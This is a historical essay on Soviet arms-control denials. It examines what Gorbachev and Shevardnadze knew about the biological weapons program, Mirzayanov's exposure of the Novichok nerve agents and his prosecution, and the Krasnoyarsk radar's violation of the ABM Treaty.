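In his three-page letter, Zaikov acknowledged that by 1985 the military had 12 biological preparations and the means of using them. Anyone who read that would understand that the program was not purely defensive. From the date of the letter, Gorbachev could not honestly say he had never heard of the program.

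Gorbachev still did not have an accurate account of the program. Hoffman calls Zaikov's version of its history and activities very selective, and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, their own president and the world. Zaikov also falsely claimed that the United States was doing the same kind of work, which gave Gorbachev a reason to regard the Soviet program as insurance and not simply as cheating.

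Baker was about to arrive in Moscow and was likely to raise the subject, so Gorbachev would have wanted a briefing even if he had known about the program for years. His request therefore does not show that he knew nothing before May 15. Hoffman says only that Gorbachev's earlier role is unclear, which is a fair summary of these eight documents but gives little weight to the Politburo discussions of 1986.

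Gorbachev's later answers to foreign leaders were evasive. On June 8, Margaret Thatcher told him that Britain had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. He replied, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." The reply conceded more than a flat denial would have. He had been sent Zaikov's letter more than three weeks earlier, but to Thatcher it might have sounded as if he was still finding out.

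In March 1991 Baker told Gorbachev that the Soviet program was colossal. Gorbachev asked whether it might be fantasy, and Baker said the Americans did not think so. By then, foreigners had made their first visits to the institutes. The next month, the new British prime minister, John Major, wrote to Gorbachev and attached a paper on the program. Whatever excuse Gorbachev had in 1985, by April 1991 he had plenty of information and could have demanded more.

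### Shevardnadze answers Baker

Shevardnadze had less power over the program than Gorbachev but had to answer for it more often. Baker handed him the first American paper on May 17, in the limousine to Zagorsk. Baker recalled him replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out."

Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze two days earlier. The two men were also working together that week. Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo (1990), a record of the party's ruling committee, lists Shevardnadze, Zaikov, Yazov and the head of the KGB among those who signed a note, also dated May 15, on the talks with Baker. The note covered the directives for the whole visit, so it does not prove that they discussed biological weapons. But unless the letter reached him late, Shevardnadze already knew when he got into the car that Baker's charge was at least partly true.

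Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in Paris in July, and they arranged to meet in Siberia on August 1. Officials met in Zaikov's office on July 27 and 30 to write Shevardnadze's reply. Both a draft and the final version survive.

In the final version, *Biological weapons*, Shevardnadze was to tell Baker that "at the present time" no Soviet activity breached the convention, and then to say, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union still had stockpiles in 1990, so the second sentence was false even if it meant only finished weapons. The first sentence was also false, but it was worded to avoid saying anything about the past.

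The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), says only that Soviet leaders had looked into the question of compliance. A sentence added in the final version says that they had also taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. A country that had always complied would not have needed to do that. Whoever added the sentence may have wanted Moscow to be able to say it had already stopped the program if the Americans proved that there had been one.

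Shevardnadze was also to offer visits to any biological site named in the American paper, and to invite American scientists to work there. These offers are weak evidence that he believed the denial, because the people who wrote them were managing the concealment, and the institutes had been removing evidence since Pasechnik left. The text even included a proposal for a law to punish anyone who violated the convention, which would have covered thousands of people carrying out state orders.

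In his memoirs, Shevardnadze wrote that Baker might have had doubts about his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here". He added that "lying is always unproductive." Hoffman takes this as a reference to the August meeting, which seems the best candidate. Shevardnadze does not mention biological weapons or say when he learned the truth. But if he had repeated a false statement in good faith, he would more likely have complained that his colleagues had deceived him. The passage reads like a very incomplete confession, and it contrasts strangely with his candor about the Krasnoyarsk radar nine months before the August meeting.

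### Why specialists read the record differently

Leitenberg told Congress that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program when he denied it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. In the same paragraph, Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. Both statements can be true, because Gorbachev could have known that the program existed and was illegal but been misled about its size and how far the military had obeyed instructions to cut it back.

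The publisher's summary of *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) says that Gorbachev tried to end the program. The 1986 discussions support the narrower claim that the leadership tried to get rid of the stockpiles. Research and development continued, and the translated documents show no sign that Gorbachev ordered it to stop.

Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before May 1990 and more interested in why he did so little afterward. One of Gorbachev's closest aides told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the program down but never did. If this is right, Gorbachev must have known the program existed, but the aide's account has no clear date, and the aide had a reason to protect Gorbachev's reputation.

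Hoffman lists several other possible reasons. Gorbachev may have cared more about nuclear weapons, or felt too weak after 1989 to take on the people who ran the program. He may have feared that a confession would damage his image as a reformer. He may also have wanted to keep something in reserve against American missile defenses, which would make him a willing participant. Most of these explanations assume that he knew. Hoffman told an audience in 2009 that Gorbachev's failure to do more "still remains a puzzle".

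Alibek's account makes Gorbachev the most culpable, saying that he approved and funded the program. Gorbachev himself told Thatcher and Baker that there were some facilities but perhaps no weapons program. The documents rule out Gorbachev's account for the period after May 15, 1990. They do not prove Alibek's account, but the 1986 discussions make it easier to believe.

There is less disagreement about Shevardnadze, mainly because fewer people have tried to work out what he knew. By one reckoning, only four men knew everything about the program: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Gorbachev's place on that list is questionable, given how selectively Zaikov briefed him. Shevardnadze is not on it, and he had to seek out more information in 1990 to deal with Baker. He probably knew that he was lying in August 1990, but not the full extent of what he was lying about.

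### What a foreign government can tell from a denial

A leader who makes a false statement about compliance may know it is false, may have signed it without asking, or may have asked and been given a false answer. Thatcher could not tell which was true of Gorbachev in June 1990. Specialists who have since read some of the Politburo's papers still disagree about the years before that.

How a foreign government should respond depends on what the leader knows. If he does not know about the program, showing him the evidence privately may be enough to get him to act. If he has been careless, a specific accusation may force him to ask questions. But if he already knows, showing him the evidence privately mostly alerts him to what the other side has found, and he will stop only if the consequences of continuing become worse.

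In May 1990, the British and American protest led Gorbachev to ask for a report, or at least a new one. But he asked the Politburo member who oversaw the military industries, and got a misleading answer. This problem would arise in any government where only the people running a secret program can explain it to the leader. A leader's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because the leader may be mistaken.

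Foreign governments can partly make up for this by giving the leader information that does not come from his own officials. The American papers contained such information, and Shevardnadze could have used them to check what Zaikov had written. Instead, the reply he took to Siberia came from Zaikov's office.

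## What did Mirzayanov reveal about chemical weapons?

Vil Mirzayanov went to the newspapers, unlike Pasechnik and Alibek, who took what they knew to foreign governments that kept most of it quiet. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, reported that a Moscow institute had developed a nerve agent more powerful than any in Western arsenals. They said the institute had kept testing the agent while Soviet and then Russian leaders campaigned for a ban on chemical weapons.

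The Russian government's disarmament adviser called such reports slanders, and the security police arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets. He was right about the new agents, though he may have been wrong about how far the work had got. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the agents until 2019.

### The man who hid the traces

Mirzayanov joined the State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology in 1965. He later headed its department for countering foreign technical intelligence, according to *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, a short biography by the Iofe Center, an archive. He told the Baltimore Sun, whose reports on the case are reproduced in Lowry's *Novichuk* (2018), that his job was to find ways to hide the chemical traces of poison gas tests. A chemical weapons laboratory is hard to identify from outside even without such efforts. Because of his job, Mirzayanov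 would have known better than almost anyone how little foreign sensors were likely to pick up.

Mirzayanov's post gave him broad but not detailed knowledge of the program. He knew that tests were going on, but he did not design the agents, and he said he had no access to technical information on how to make them. He also had a legal reason to say this, since describing the work would have been a crime if he had developed the agents himself, and his interrogator kept pressing him to admit that he had.

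The program's code name was Foliant, and its scientists called some of their products Novichok, Russian for "newcomer". Outsiders now use that name for several families of nerve agents. Former Soviet scientists say the first of them was made in the 1970s at the institute's branch in Shikhany, near the Volga. Some reports give a starting date of 1982 or 1987, probably because they refer to later work on binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals combine on the way to the target.

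### Going to the press, twice

Mirzayanov first wrote about the institute's work in a Moscow tabloid in 1991. His wife, Nuria, said that nobody in the West reacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero*. His superiors noticed, and he was among the first to go when the institute cut its staff early in 1992. Mirzayanov said that he had also appealed to the mayor of Moscow and two liberal legislators, and that they had not acted. He published the first article while he still worked at the institute, so it was not retaliation for losing his job.

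Fyodorov, an environmental activist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, persuaded him to try again. On September 15, 1992, the two men visited Will Englund, the Sun's Moscow correspondent, and told him that the weekly Moscow News was about to print their article. Englund recalled in the NZ Herald that they hoped Western coverage would give them some protection. The Western experts he consulted that day were very skeptical.

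The Moscow News article described "industrial quantities" of the agent, binary weapons made from it, and field tests in Uzbekistan that had ended only in the first months of 1992. It also reported that in 1991 Gorbachev had given the weapon's creators the Lenin Prize, one of the highest Soviet honors. The article named General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy commander of the Soviet chemical troops, as the man behind the weapon. By then Kuntsevich was President Yeltsin's adviser on chemical and biological disarmament.

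Negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention less than two weeks before the article appeared, as US senator Moynihan (1994) pointed out in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*. The article therefore came too late to influence it, although governments did not sign the convention until January.

Englund spent the next month looking for other scientists from the institute. His second, fuller article, published on October 18, described the Novichok work and quoted Eduard Sarkisian, a toxicologist who still worked there. The article was much stronger evidence than the first because it did not depend on a single former employee's account.

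### A secret law and a closed trial

Four days later, security police raided the homes of Mirzayanov, Fyodorov and Sarkisian and took all three to Lefortovo Prison. They let Fyodorov and Sarkisian go that evening but held Mirzayanov for 11 days. Fyodorov avoided charges because he had never signed a secrecy pledge, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*.

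Investigators charged Mirzayanov under a secret part of the law on state secrets. His lawyer, Alexander Asnis, could not read that part because he had no security clearance. The charge rested on an affidavit in which the institute's director, Viktor Petrunin, accused Mirzayanov of revealing the development of new chemical weapons, plans to produce them, and where this work took place.

When Mirzayanov was arrested, the official list of state secrets did not include chemical weapons. David Wise, an American writer on intelligence who interviewed Mirzayanov at length, guessed that the government had not wanted to advertise having them. On March 30, 1993, five months after the arrest, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a top-secret order adding chemical weapons to the list. Mirzayanov came across the order while preparing his defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower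 Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'*.

The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. Russian voters had just approved a constitution that barred prosecutions under unpublished laws, and Mirzayanov refused to take part in the trial. The judges ordered his arrest, even though the prosecutor told them the grounds were insufficient, and he stayed in jail until February 22. Of the three chemical weapons specialists who testified, one thought Mirzayanov had damaged the country's defenses, and the other two thought he had given away no state secrets.

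By this time he had considerable support. Russian newspapers had taken his side from the start, and human rights groups in Moscow had found him a lawyer. Gale Colby and Irene Goldman campaigned for his release. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had earlier doubted the émigrés' stories about Sverdlovsk, wrote to The New York Times urging Russia to drop the case. American diplomats protested repeatedly.

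On March 11, 1994, the acting prosecutor general closed the case, saying that Mirzayanov had committed no crime. Englund, however, writes that the government was under pressure from the United States and Germany and desperate for an excuse to drop it. His interpreter supplied one by declaring that the official record of Englund's interrogation was inaccurate.

### How the prosecution confirmed the story

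While Kuntsevich was denying that Russia had any new weapons, Fyodorov asked his interrogator why he was sitting in Lefortovo if it was all a lie, and got no answer. In his letter, which Waller quotes in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, Lederberg similarly argued that if Russia did not drop the case, outsiders would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth.

This argument is good but limited. A government has no reason to treat a made-up claim as a state secret, but it might prosecute someone for naming a real laboratory even if he was wrong about the work done there.

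A letter in the case file largely removes that doubt. On April 29, 1993, General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, wrote to the security ministry's investigators about the damage Mirzayanov had done. He complained that Mirzayanov had disclosed "the results of our chemical weapons research and development", including details Russia would not be giving other countries in its future declarations. The Russian news outlet Proekt obtained the letter and published parts of it in *The Secret Folio* (2018). Kolesnikov was writing to investigators building a case, not to the public, and he treated the research as real, though he did not vouch for every detail in the articles.

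Other insiders could confirm more of those details. Vladimir Uglev, a chemist at Shikhany who had made some of the agents, came forward in February 1993 to support Mirzayanov, relying on his legal immunity as a local councilor. The security police soon began investigating him too, and his former boss asked the council to remove his immunity. Andrei Zheleznyakov, who had been disabled by a small leak in the Moscow laboratory in 1987, told his story to journalists late in 1992 and died in July 1993.

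Vladimir Petrenko, a former army lieutenant, said the military had exposed him to an experimental poison at Shikhany in 1982. Russian courts later accepted that the experiment took place but not that it had harmed him. Uglev thought the poison might have been a Novichok agent, but nobody has established this.

Uglev disagreed with Mirzayanov about the binary weapon, telling Proekt that the scientists never managed to make a binary version of their most successful agent. He said Kuntsevich admitted to him in 1995 that the program's leaders had won the Lenin Prize by deceiving the Soviet leadership about this. A former employee had earlier told a Russian magazine that the generals instead based their prize application on an older nerve agent. In either version, Gorbachev may have approved the prize without knowing what the institute had achieved. That would fit the way officials misled him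 about biological weapons.

The two chemists also disagreed about how much of the new agents the Soviet Union had made. Uglev estimated about 200 kilograms and Mirzayanov up to 10 tons. Uglev had been much closer to the laboratory work, which is a reason to prefer his account of the binary weapon but a weaker reason to prefer his estimate of the quantity, since a laboratory chemist might not have known everything the production plants made.

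### Did the work break any promise?

Officials also argued that the work would have been allowed even if the reports were true. Nikolai Pyatkov of the Russian Foreign Ministry pointed out in 1992 that nobody had yet signed the convention banning development. Kuntsevich told Englund, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules." The government maintained that it had nothing to report because it had never renounced defensive research and had not stockpiled Novichok.

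This was a strong legal defense of the research, since no treaty in force yet banned it. But the claim that the work was defensive is hard to believe. A country may make a little of a new poison to test its gas masks, but Proekt found an April 1990 technical assignment, approved by Petrunin, that brought in staff from a plant making aerial bombs.

The defense also depends on how much the Soviet Union produced and when. If it made tons of a new agent after April 1987, Gorbachev's announcement that it had stopped producing chemical weapons was false. But neither Uglev's estimate nor Mirzayanov's includes production dates.

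Some of Mirzayanov's supporters overstated their case. When Mirzayanov spoke, Russia was not yet required to tell Washington which agents it was developing, because the 1989 memorandum on exchanging data did not cover development laboratories until its second phase. Waller nevertheless held Kuntsevich largely responsible for a breach of the memorandum, on the grounds that Russia had not disclosed these agents by December 1993.

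The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, found it strange that Russia would prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity "contrary to a treaty obligation". Russia had signed the convention by the time of the trial but had not ratified it, and Mirzayanov had described work done before the signing.

Kolesnikov's letter raises the more serious question of what Russia meant to do once the convention applied. His remark about future declarations suggests that officials planned to hide some of the research from other members. But he also complained that Mirzayanov had spoken before the proper time for publishing information about development sites, so officials apparently expected to reveal something.

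### What Western governments already knew

Mirzayanov revealed Novichok to the public, but some governments already knew about it, contrary to Wise's 1994 statement that nobody had known until Mirzayanov spoke. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew about the program and the agents by the 1990s. These governments did not try to bring the agents into the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon.

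One of those sources may have been another Russian scientist. In 2018 several German news organizations reported that an informant of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had offered a Novichok sample in the early 1990s in return for asylum for himself and his family. According to *German intelligence got Novichok sample in 1990s* (Pearson, 2018), some German officials worried that accepting it would make Germany look as if it wanted its own chemical weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl eventually let the sample go to a Swedish laboratory. The Swedes gave Germany the formula but not the sample, and Kohl had the information shared with close allies, including the United States and Britain.

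The German government would not comment on the story, and the Swedish government said it knew of no involvement. If the story is true, an insider gave Western governments physical evidence, which Mirzayanov never offered. But "early 1990s" is too vague to show whether those governments had the evidence before Mirzayanov's article or before the treaty text was finished.

According to The Citizen, Mirzayanov said the treaty's lists omitted the agents because Russia had kept them secret. That explains why they were missing at first, but not why Western governments left them off for another quarter of a century.

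Waller, in *The chemical weapons coverup*, gave a harsher explanation: Washington hid facts that were inconvenient for the treaty. He pointed to a leaked Pentagon report on the agents, which was classified only as "secret" and contained little that the press had not already printed. The classification level is weak evidence of a motive, but officials could hardly keep Novichok's existence secret by staying quiet after Mirzayanov had revealed it. They could still protect the formulas, which he had not published.

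Mirzayanov at first criticized the convention, which made him popular with its American opponents. He later changed his mind and, in a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mirzayanov Expresses Strong Support*, urged Senator Richard Lugar to support ratification. He argued from his experience inside the Russian program that a ban was necessary.

In 2002 the Bush administration told Congress that it could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control, partly because it wanted more information about the new agents, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). But the US government did not want other governments discussing the agents' chemistry. In 2008 Mirzayanov published a memoir with technical details he had kept out of his articles. The next April, the US State Department sent a cable, *Australia Group* (2009), to its delegates before a meeting of the Australia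 Group, whose members coordinate export controls. It told them to avoid any substantive discussion of the book. If others raised it, the delegates were to claim to be unfamiliar with it and quietly discourage the conversation.

### Onto the treaty's lists

The convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so it covered Novichok from the day it took effect, although some critics claimed otherwise. But its lists of chemicals determine what members must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely check. A country making a small amount of an agent on Schedule 1, the strictest list, generally has to declare the facility and let inspectors in. These rules did not apply to Novichok while it was unlisted.

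Uglev warned in 1993 that the new agents might escape official control. Two years later a poison killed the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi, and prosecutors traced it to Leonid Rink, a laboratory head at Shikhany. Mirzayanov examined the formula in the case materials and identified the poison as Novichok. A security officer testified in 2001 that when he investigated Rink for making a poison, his superiors told him they could not prosecute because the substance was too new to be on Russia's list of poisons.

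In March 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after being exposed to the agent from a discarded bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

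Russia denied the attack, and its OPCW ambassador denied that Moscow had ever worked on this type of poison. TASS reported that Russia's Defense Ministry also noted that the OPCW had known about Mirzayanov's book and done nothing. That criticism was fair, but it did not make the denial more believable.

In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of the agents to Schedule 1. Russia responded with its own proposal, and in April 2019 it formally objected to the joint one, which kept it from taking effect. Russia then dropped one disputed group of chemicals from its proposal. The members adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019 (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). This was the first change to the schedules, and it came 27 years after the Moscow News article.

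Russia's proposal included an agent that Mirzayanov had described and the three Western governments had left out. Russian officials could have taken it from his book, so including it was not an admission. But they were asking the world to restrict a chemical that had become public through Mirzayanov, whom Russia had put on trial for talking about such work.

The change took effect in June 2020, but it did not require members to declare sites they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute's buildings at Shikhany. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if Russia finished the demolition in time, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

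## What did Shevardnadze's admission add to the satellite evidence on Krasnoyarsk?

Shevardnadze's admission in October 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty told the United States almost nothing new, but it ended the argument about the radar's purpose and cleared the way for tearing it down. The United States had learned of the radar without a defector, from a satellite photograph taken in 1983. By 1986 the CIA had worked out what the radar was for and why the Soviets had put it in the wrong place. When Shevardnadze made his admission, American officials had been telling Moscow for six years that the radar violated the treaty.

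### What the satellites found

Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) says the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as one of a series of new early-warning radars. American analysts found it only in July 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* credits a satellite on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that builders had by then been at work for several years. Analysts had missed the site despite its size, with one building nearly 500 feet long and another that would rise 30 stories. Presumably few people were searching central Siberia for a kind of radar that the treaty allowed only near the borders.

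The discovery still came years before the radar could have worked, as the treaty's negotiators had intended. Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz of this in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo. Both sides had recognized in 1972 that large radars take longer to build than anything else in a missile defense. If neither side had such radars in its interior, neither could build a nationwide defense quickly.

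Anyone could check the radar's position and direction against Article VI of the treaty, which required new early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward. The radar stood deep inside the country and faced northeast across Siberia toward Alaska, so if it was an early-warning radar, it violated the treaty.

### Three possible purposes

The Soviet Union denied that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar. In Geneva in 1983, General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the commission that handled disputes about the ABM Treaty, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction. Starodubov called the charge groundless and said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The exchange became public when a reporter obtained a secret American report, which Gertz (1985) described in *Siberian radar facility called most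 serious ABM violation*.

Ellis had good answers to the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The radar closely resembled others that Soviet officials had identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in Soviet missile-warning coverage. It was also in the wrong place to watch Soviet spacecraft take off, enter orbit or land. But the Soviet explanation did contain some truth. Podvig writes that Soviet planners gave all their early-warning radars a second job tracking satellites, so this one would probably have tracked some too.

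Some American officials suspected a third purpose, "battle management", which means tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors at them. This would also have been illegal at Krasnoyarsk, because the treaty confined such radars to test ranges and the one area each side could defend. The Americans could therefore show a violation without knowing whether the radar was for early warning or battle management. But battle management would be more alarming, because it would suggest that Moscow was preparing to abandon the treaty, whereas an early-warning radar in the wrong place could be a shortcut.

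According to Gertz, the secret report's analysts calculated that a radar on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes of warning, so they doubted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was built for early warning. Their argument assumes that Soviet planners would have spent whatever was needed to gain those six minutes. Others in the government were less sure that the purpose was battle management. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that analysts disagreed about how suitable the radar was for battle management, since such a large fixed target would be easy to attack.

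### Why the radar was in the wrong place

The CIA had a better explanation within months. The full title of *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (CIA, 1986) describes the radar as closing the final gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. In *The Glasnost tours*, Hoffman (2010) writes that the analysts correctly identified this purpose and why the Soviets chose the site, which was to save money by building near existing transportation.

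The CIA did not declassify the paper until 2000 and released only part of it, so outsiders cannot rule out that a human source contributed to it. Its conclusion did not settle the public debate. More than a year after the paper, the Reagan administration was still describing the radar as part of a system for directing missile defenses.

Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, described the decision from the inside in a 1995 book, which Michael Krepon summarizes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal site was available near Norilsk, in the far north, but the weather there was brutal and builders would have had no infrastructure. After a long debate among officials, the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site. The space-tracking story served as the public explanation.

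This account adds that officials had considered a site that complied with the treaty and rejected it, which photographs could not show. The violation was therefore deliberate, even though the motive was to save money. But Savel'yev and Detinov published the account six years after Shevardnadze's speech, so it played no part in settling the dispute.

By the end of 1986, the Soviet leadership's own staff had conceded the violation in writing. Gates had raised the radar in a speech in San Francisco that November, and Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official whose papers also document the biological program, reviewed the speech point by point for his superiors. In his note of December 24, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland to cover the northeast. He also recorded that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans the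 radar was for space tracking and that the Americans disputed this.

### Visitors inside an empty radar

In September 1987, Soviet officials let three Democratic congressmen, four of their staff and two American scientists into the site. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, had arranged the trip. That February the Central Committee had rejected his proposal to show Americans another secret installation, partly because the visitors would see how old its equipment was.

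The group spent four hours at Krasnoyarsk, took about 1,000 photographs and carried home samples of the concrete. Nine months after Katayev's note, their hosts told them the radar was for tracking satellites. The visitors found poor workmanship, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two more years of work remaining. They announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" and was unlikely ever to be usable for missile defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

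The group's conclusion was strange, because its own electronics expert, Anthony Battista, thought the radar was most likely for early warning, and an early-warning radar was illegal there. The visitors may have meant that the unfinished radar had not yet been "deployed", which is the treaty's word. According to Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in Asia Times, their written report said that as an early-warning radar it broke the letter of the treaty but not its spirit.

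The shoddy construction was poor evidence in any case. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* pointed out that Soviet military equipment was often crude and that a radar has to stand above ground whatever its purpose. Early-warning and battle-management radars operate at different frequencies, but the electronics had not yet been installed. The visitors could therefore learn little about the radar's purpose beyond what analysts had already inferred from its position. Shultz later told Shevardnadze that the visit had "confirmed what we already knew".

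### Two years of bargaining

On October 23, 1987, Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop construction for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. The Los Angeles Times later dated the halt to October 1988, but a Soviet policy paper written the next month discusses a moratorium of more than a year, which fits Hoffman's 1987 date.

Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed that paper on November 21, 1987. The National Security Archive has published it in translation as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The officials wanted to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for limits on two American radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which they said violated the ABM Treaty because they were outside American territory. As a last resort, the officials would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk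 if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. That promise would have helped Moscow restrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop missile defenses.

The United States answered that the radars at Thule and Fylingdales were older than the treaty, which allowed modernization. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, objected that the new radars were a different and much more powerful type. His objection was legitimate, but Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty whether or not those radars did.

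Karpov was more candid over lunch in August 1988, while the two governments were reviewing the treaty in Geneva. He told William Burns, the head of the American delegation, that Moscow recognized the radar was in the wrong location. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he offered, because the radar had cost so much, to restrict it to tracking objects in space. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and he asked the Americans not to gloat if Moscow gave in.

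The review ended without agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States threatened to call the radar a "material breach" of the treaty, which could have given it legal grounds to withdraw, and said new nuclear arms agreements were "impossible" while the radar stood.

In September 1988, Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into an international center for space research. Shevardnadze defended the idea to Shultz with some emotion that month, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He asked Shultz to imagine that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and argued that its offers would solve the problem even then, but he would not say there had been a violation. Soviet negotiators were willing to destroy only the transmitter's antenna, while the Americans wanted both antennas removed, along with the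 two buildings that held them.

### Did the leadership need four years to learn the truth?

Shevardnadze admitted the violation in his first speech to the Supreme Soviet, the legislature, on October 23, 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that he compared the radar's size to that of the Egyptian pyramids, called it an "open violation" of the treaty, and said the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters" with it. Hoffman quotes him as saying that the country's leaders had needed time "to get acquainted with the whole truth".

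Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the paper on the radar two years earlier. The signature is good evidence but not quite a confession, since the paper sets out the American charge in detail without ever stating that it is correct. But after discussing Krasnoyarsk, the paper says that "all other" American accusations are biased and do not correspond to reality. The word "other" is hard to explain unless the signers thought this accusation was different. They were also prepared to give up the equipment, but only if they got something in return.

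Shevardnadze very probably knew the essential facts about the radar by late 1987 and almost certainly knew them by the autumn of 1988. There is no evidence that he read Katayev's 1986 note, but by August 1988 his arms control chief was telling the Americans that the radar was in the wrong place, and a few weeks later Shevardnadze asked Shultz to imagine a violation.

On a more generous reading, the "whole truth" included who had chosen the site and why, which Shevardnadze may have learned late. He and Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, after others had made the decision, and the military had reasons to keep its history vague. His explanation may therefore be accurate for the first year or two, but it does not account for the last two years, when Soviet officials were mostly trying to get something in return for the radar or to save part of it.

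### What the admission changed

By 1989, the Soviet Union's denials were doing it considerable harm and persuading few people. According to a message from President Reagan published by the American Presidency Project, the US Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 to call the radar a clear violation and demand its removal. Krepon notes that prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, had also publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. The radar blocked a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Gorbachev wanted. It also gave Reagan's supporters an argument for the missile defenses that Moscow was trying to stop.

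The radar had limited military value. Podvig argues that the gap in radar coverage it was meant to close never posed a serious risk, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not suited to destroying Soviet forces in a first strike.

In September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. That month in Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen its location for convenience and cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reports that he also dropped the Soviet demand that a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons depend on limits to missile defense. Moscow had wanted a promise about missile defenses in exchange for dismantling the radar, so it had less reason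 to keep the radar after dropping that demand.

The public speech came a month later, so Baker already knew what Shevardnadze would concede. The open admission still mattered because the space-tracking exemption had been the only legal defense of the radar, and no Soviet official could plausibly use it again.

Shevardnadze's word was weaker evidence about why the Soviet Union had broken the rule, since a government would rather admit to saving money than to preparing a forbidden nationwide defense. The CIA's analysis and the later account by Savel'yev and Detinov are more persuasive about the motive than his statements. Katayev's note also helps, because he told his own superiors that the antenna faced northeast to cover the direction of a missile threat.

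Shevardnadze was also admitting to a decision that others had made. In the same speech he condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which was also decided in 1979, and said that he and Gorbachev had learned of it from the radio and newspapers. By contrast, the biological weapons program, which he denied to Baker nine months later, had continued under Gorbachev.

The dismantling took longer to start than the speech might have suggested. In May 1990, an American source finally reported evidence that work had begun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. Washington had waited for signs of demolition at the site rather than relying on the promise alone.

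## Why did these insiders speak so late?

Shevardnadze admitted to the Krasnoyarsk radar ten years after the Soviet government approved it. People who worked on biological weapons kept silent for much longer.

| Case | Program begun | First outside suspicion | First major insider disclosure | Publication | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1971 | 1980, over the Sverdlovsk outbreak | October 1989, Pasechnik to Britain | January 1993 | 1992 |
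| New nerve agents | 1970s | October 1987, when experts doubted a Soviet display | 1991, Mirzayanov to the press | 1991, widely noticed in 1992 | None |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979 | July 1983 | August 1988, Karpov in private | October 1989 | October 1989 |

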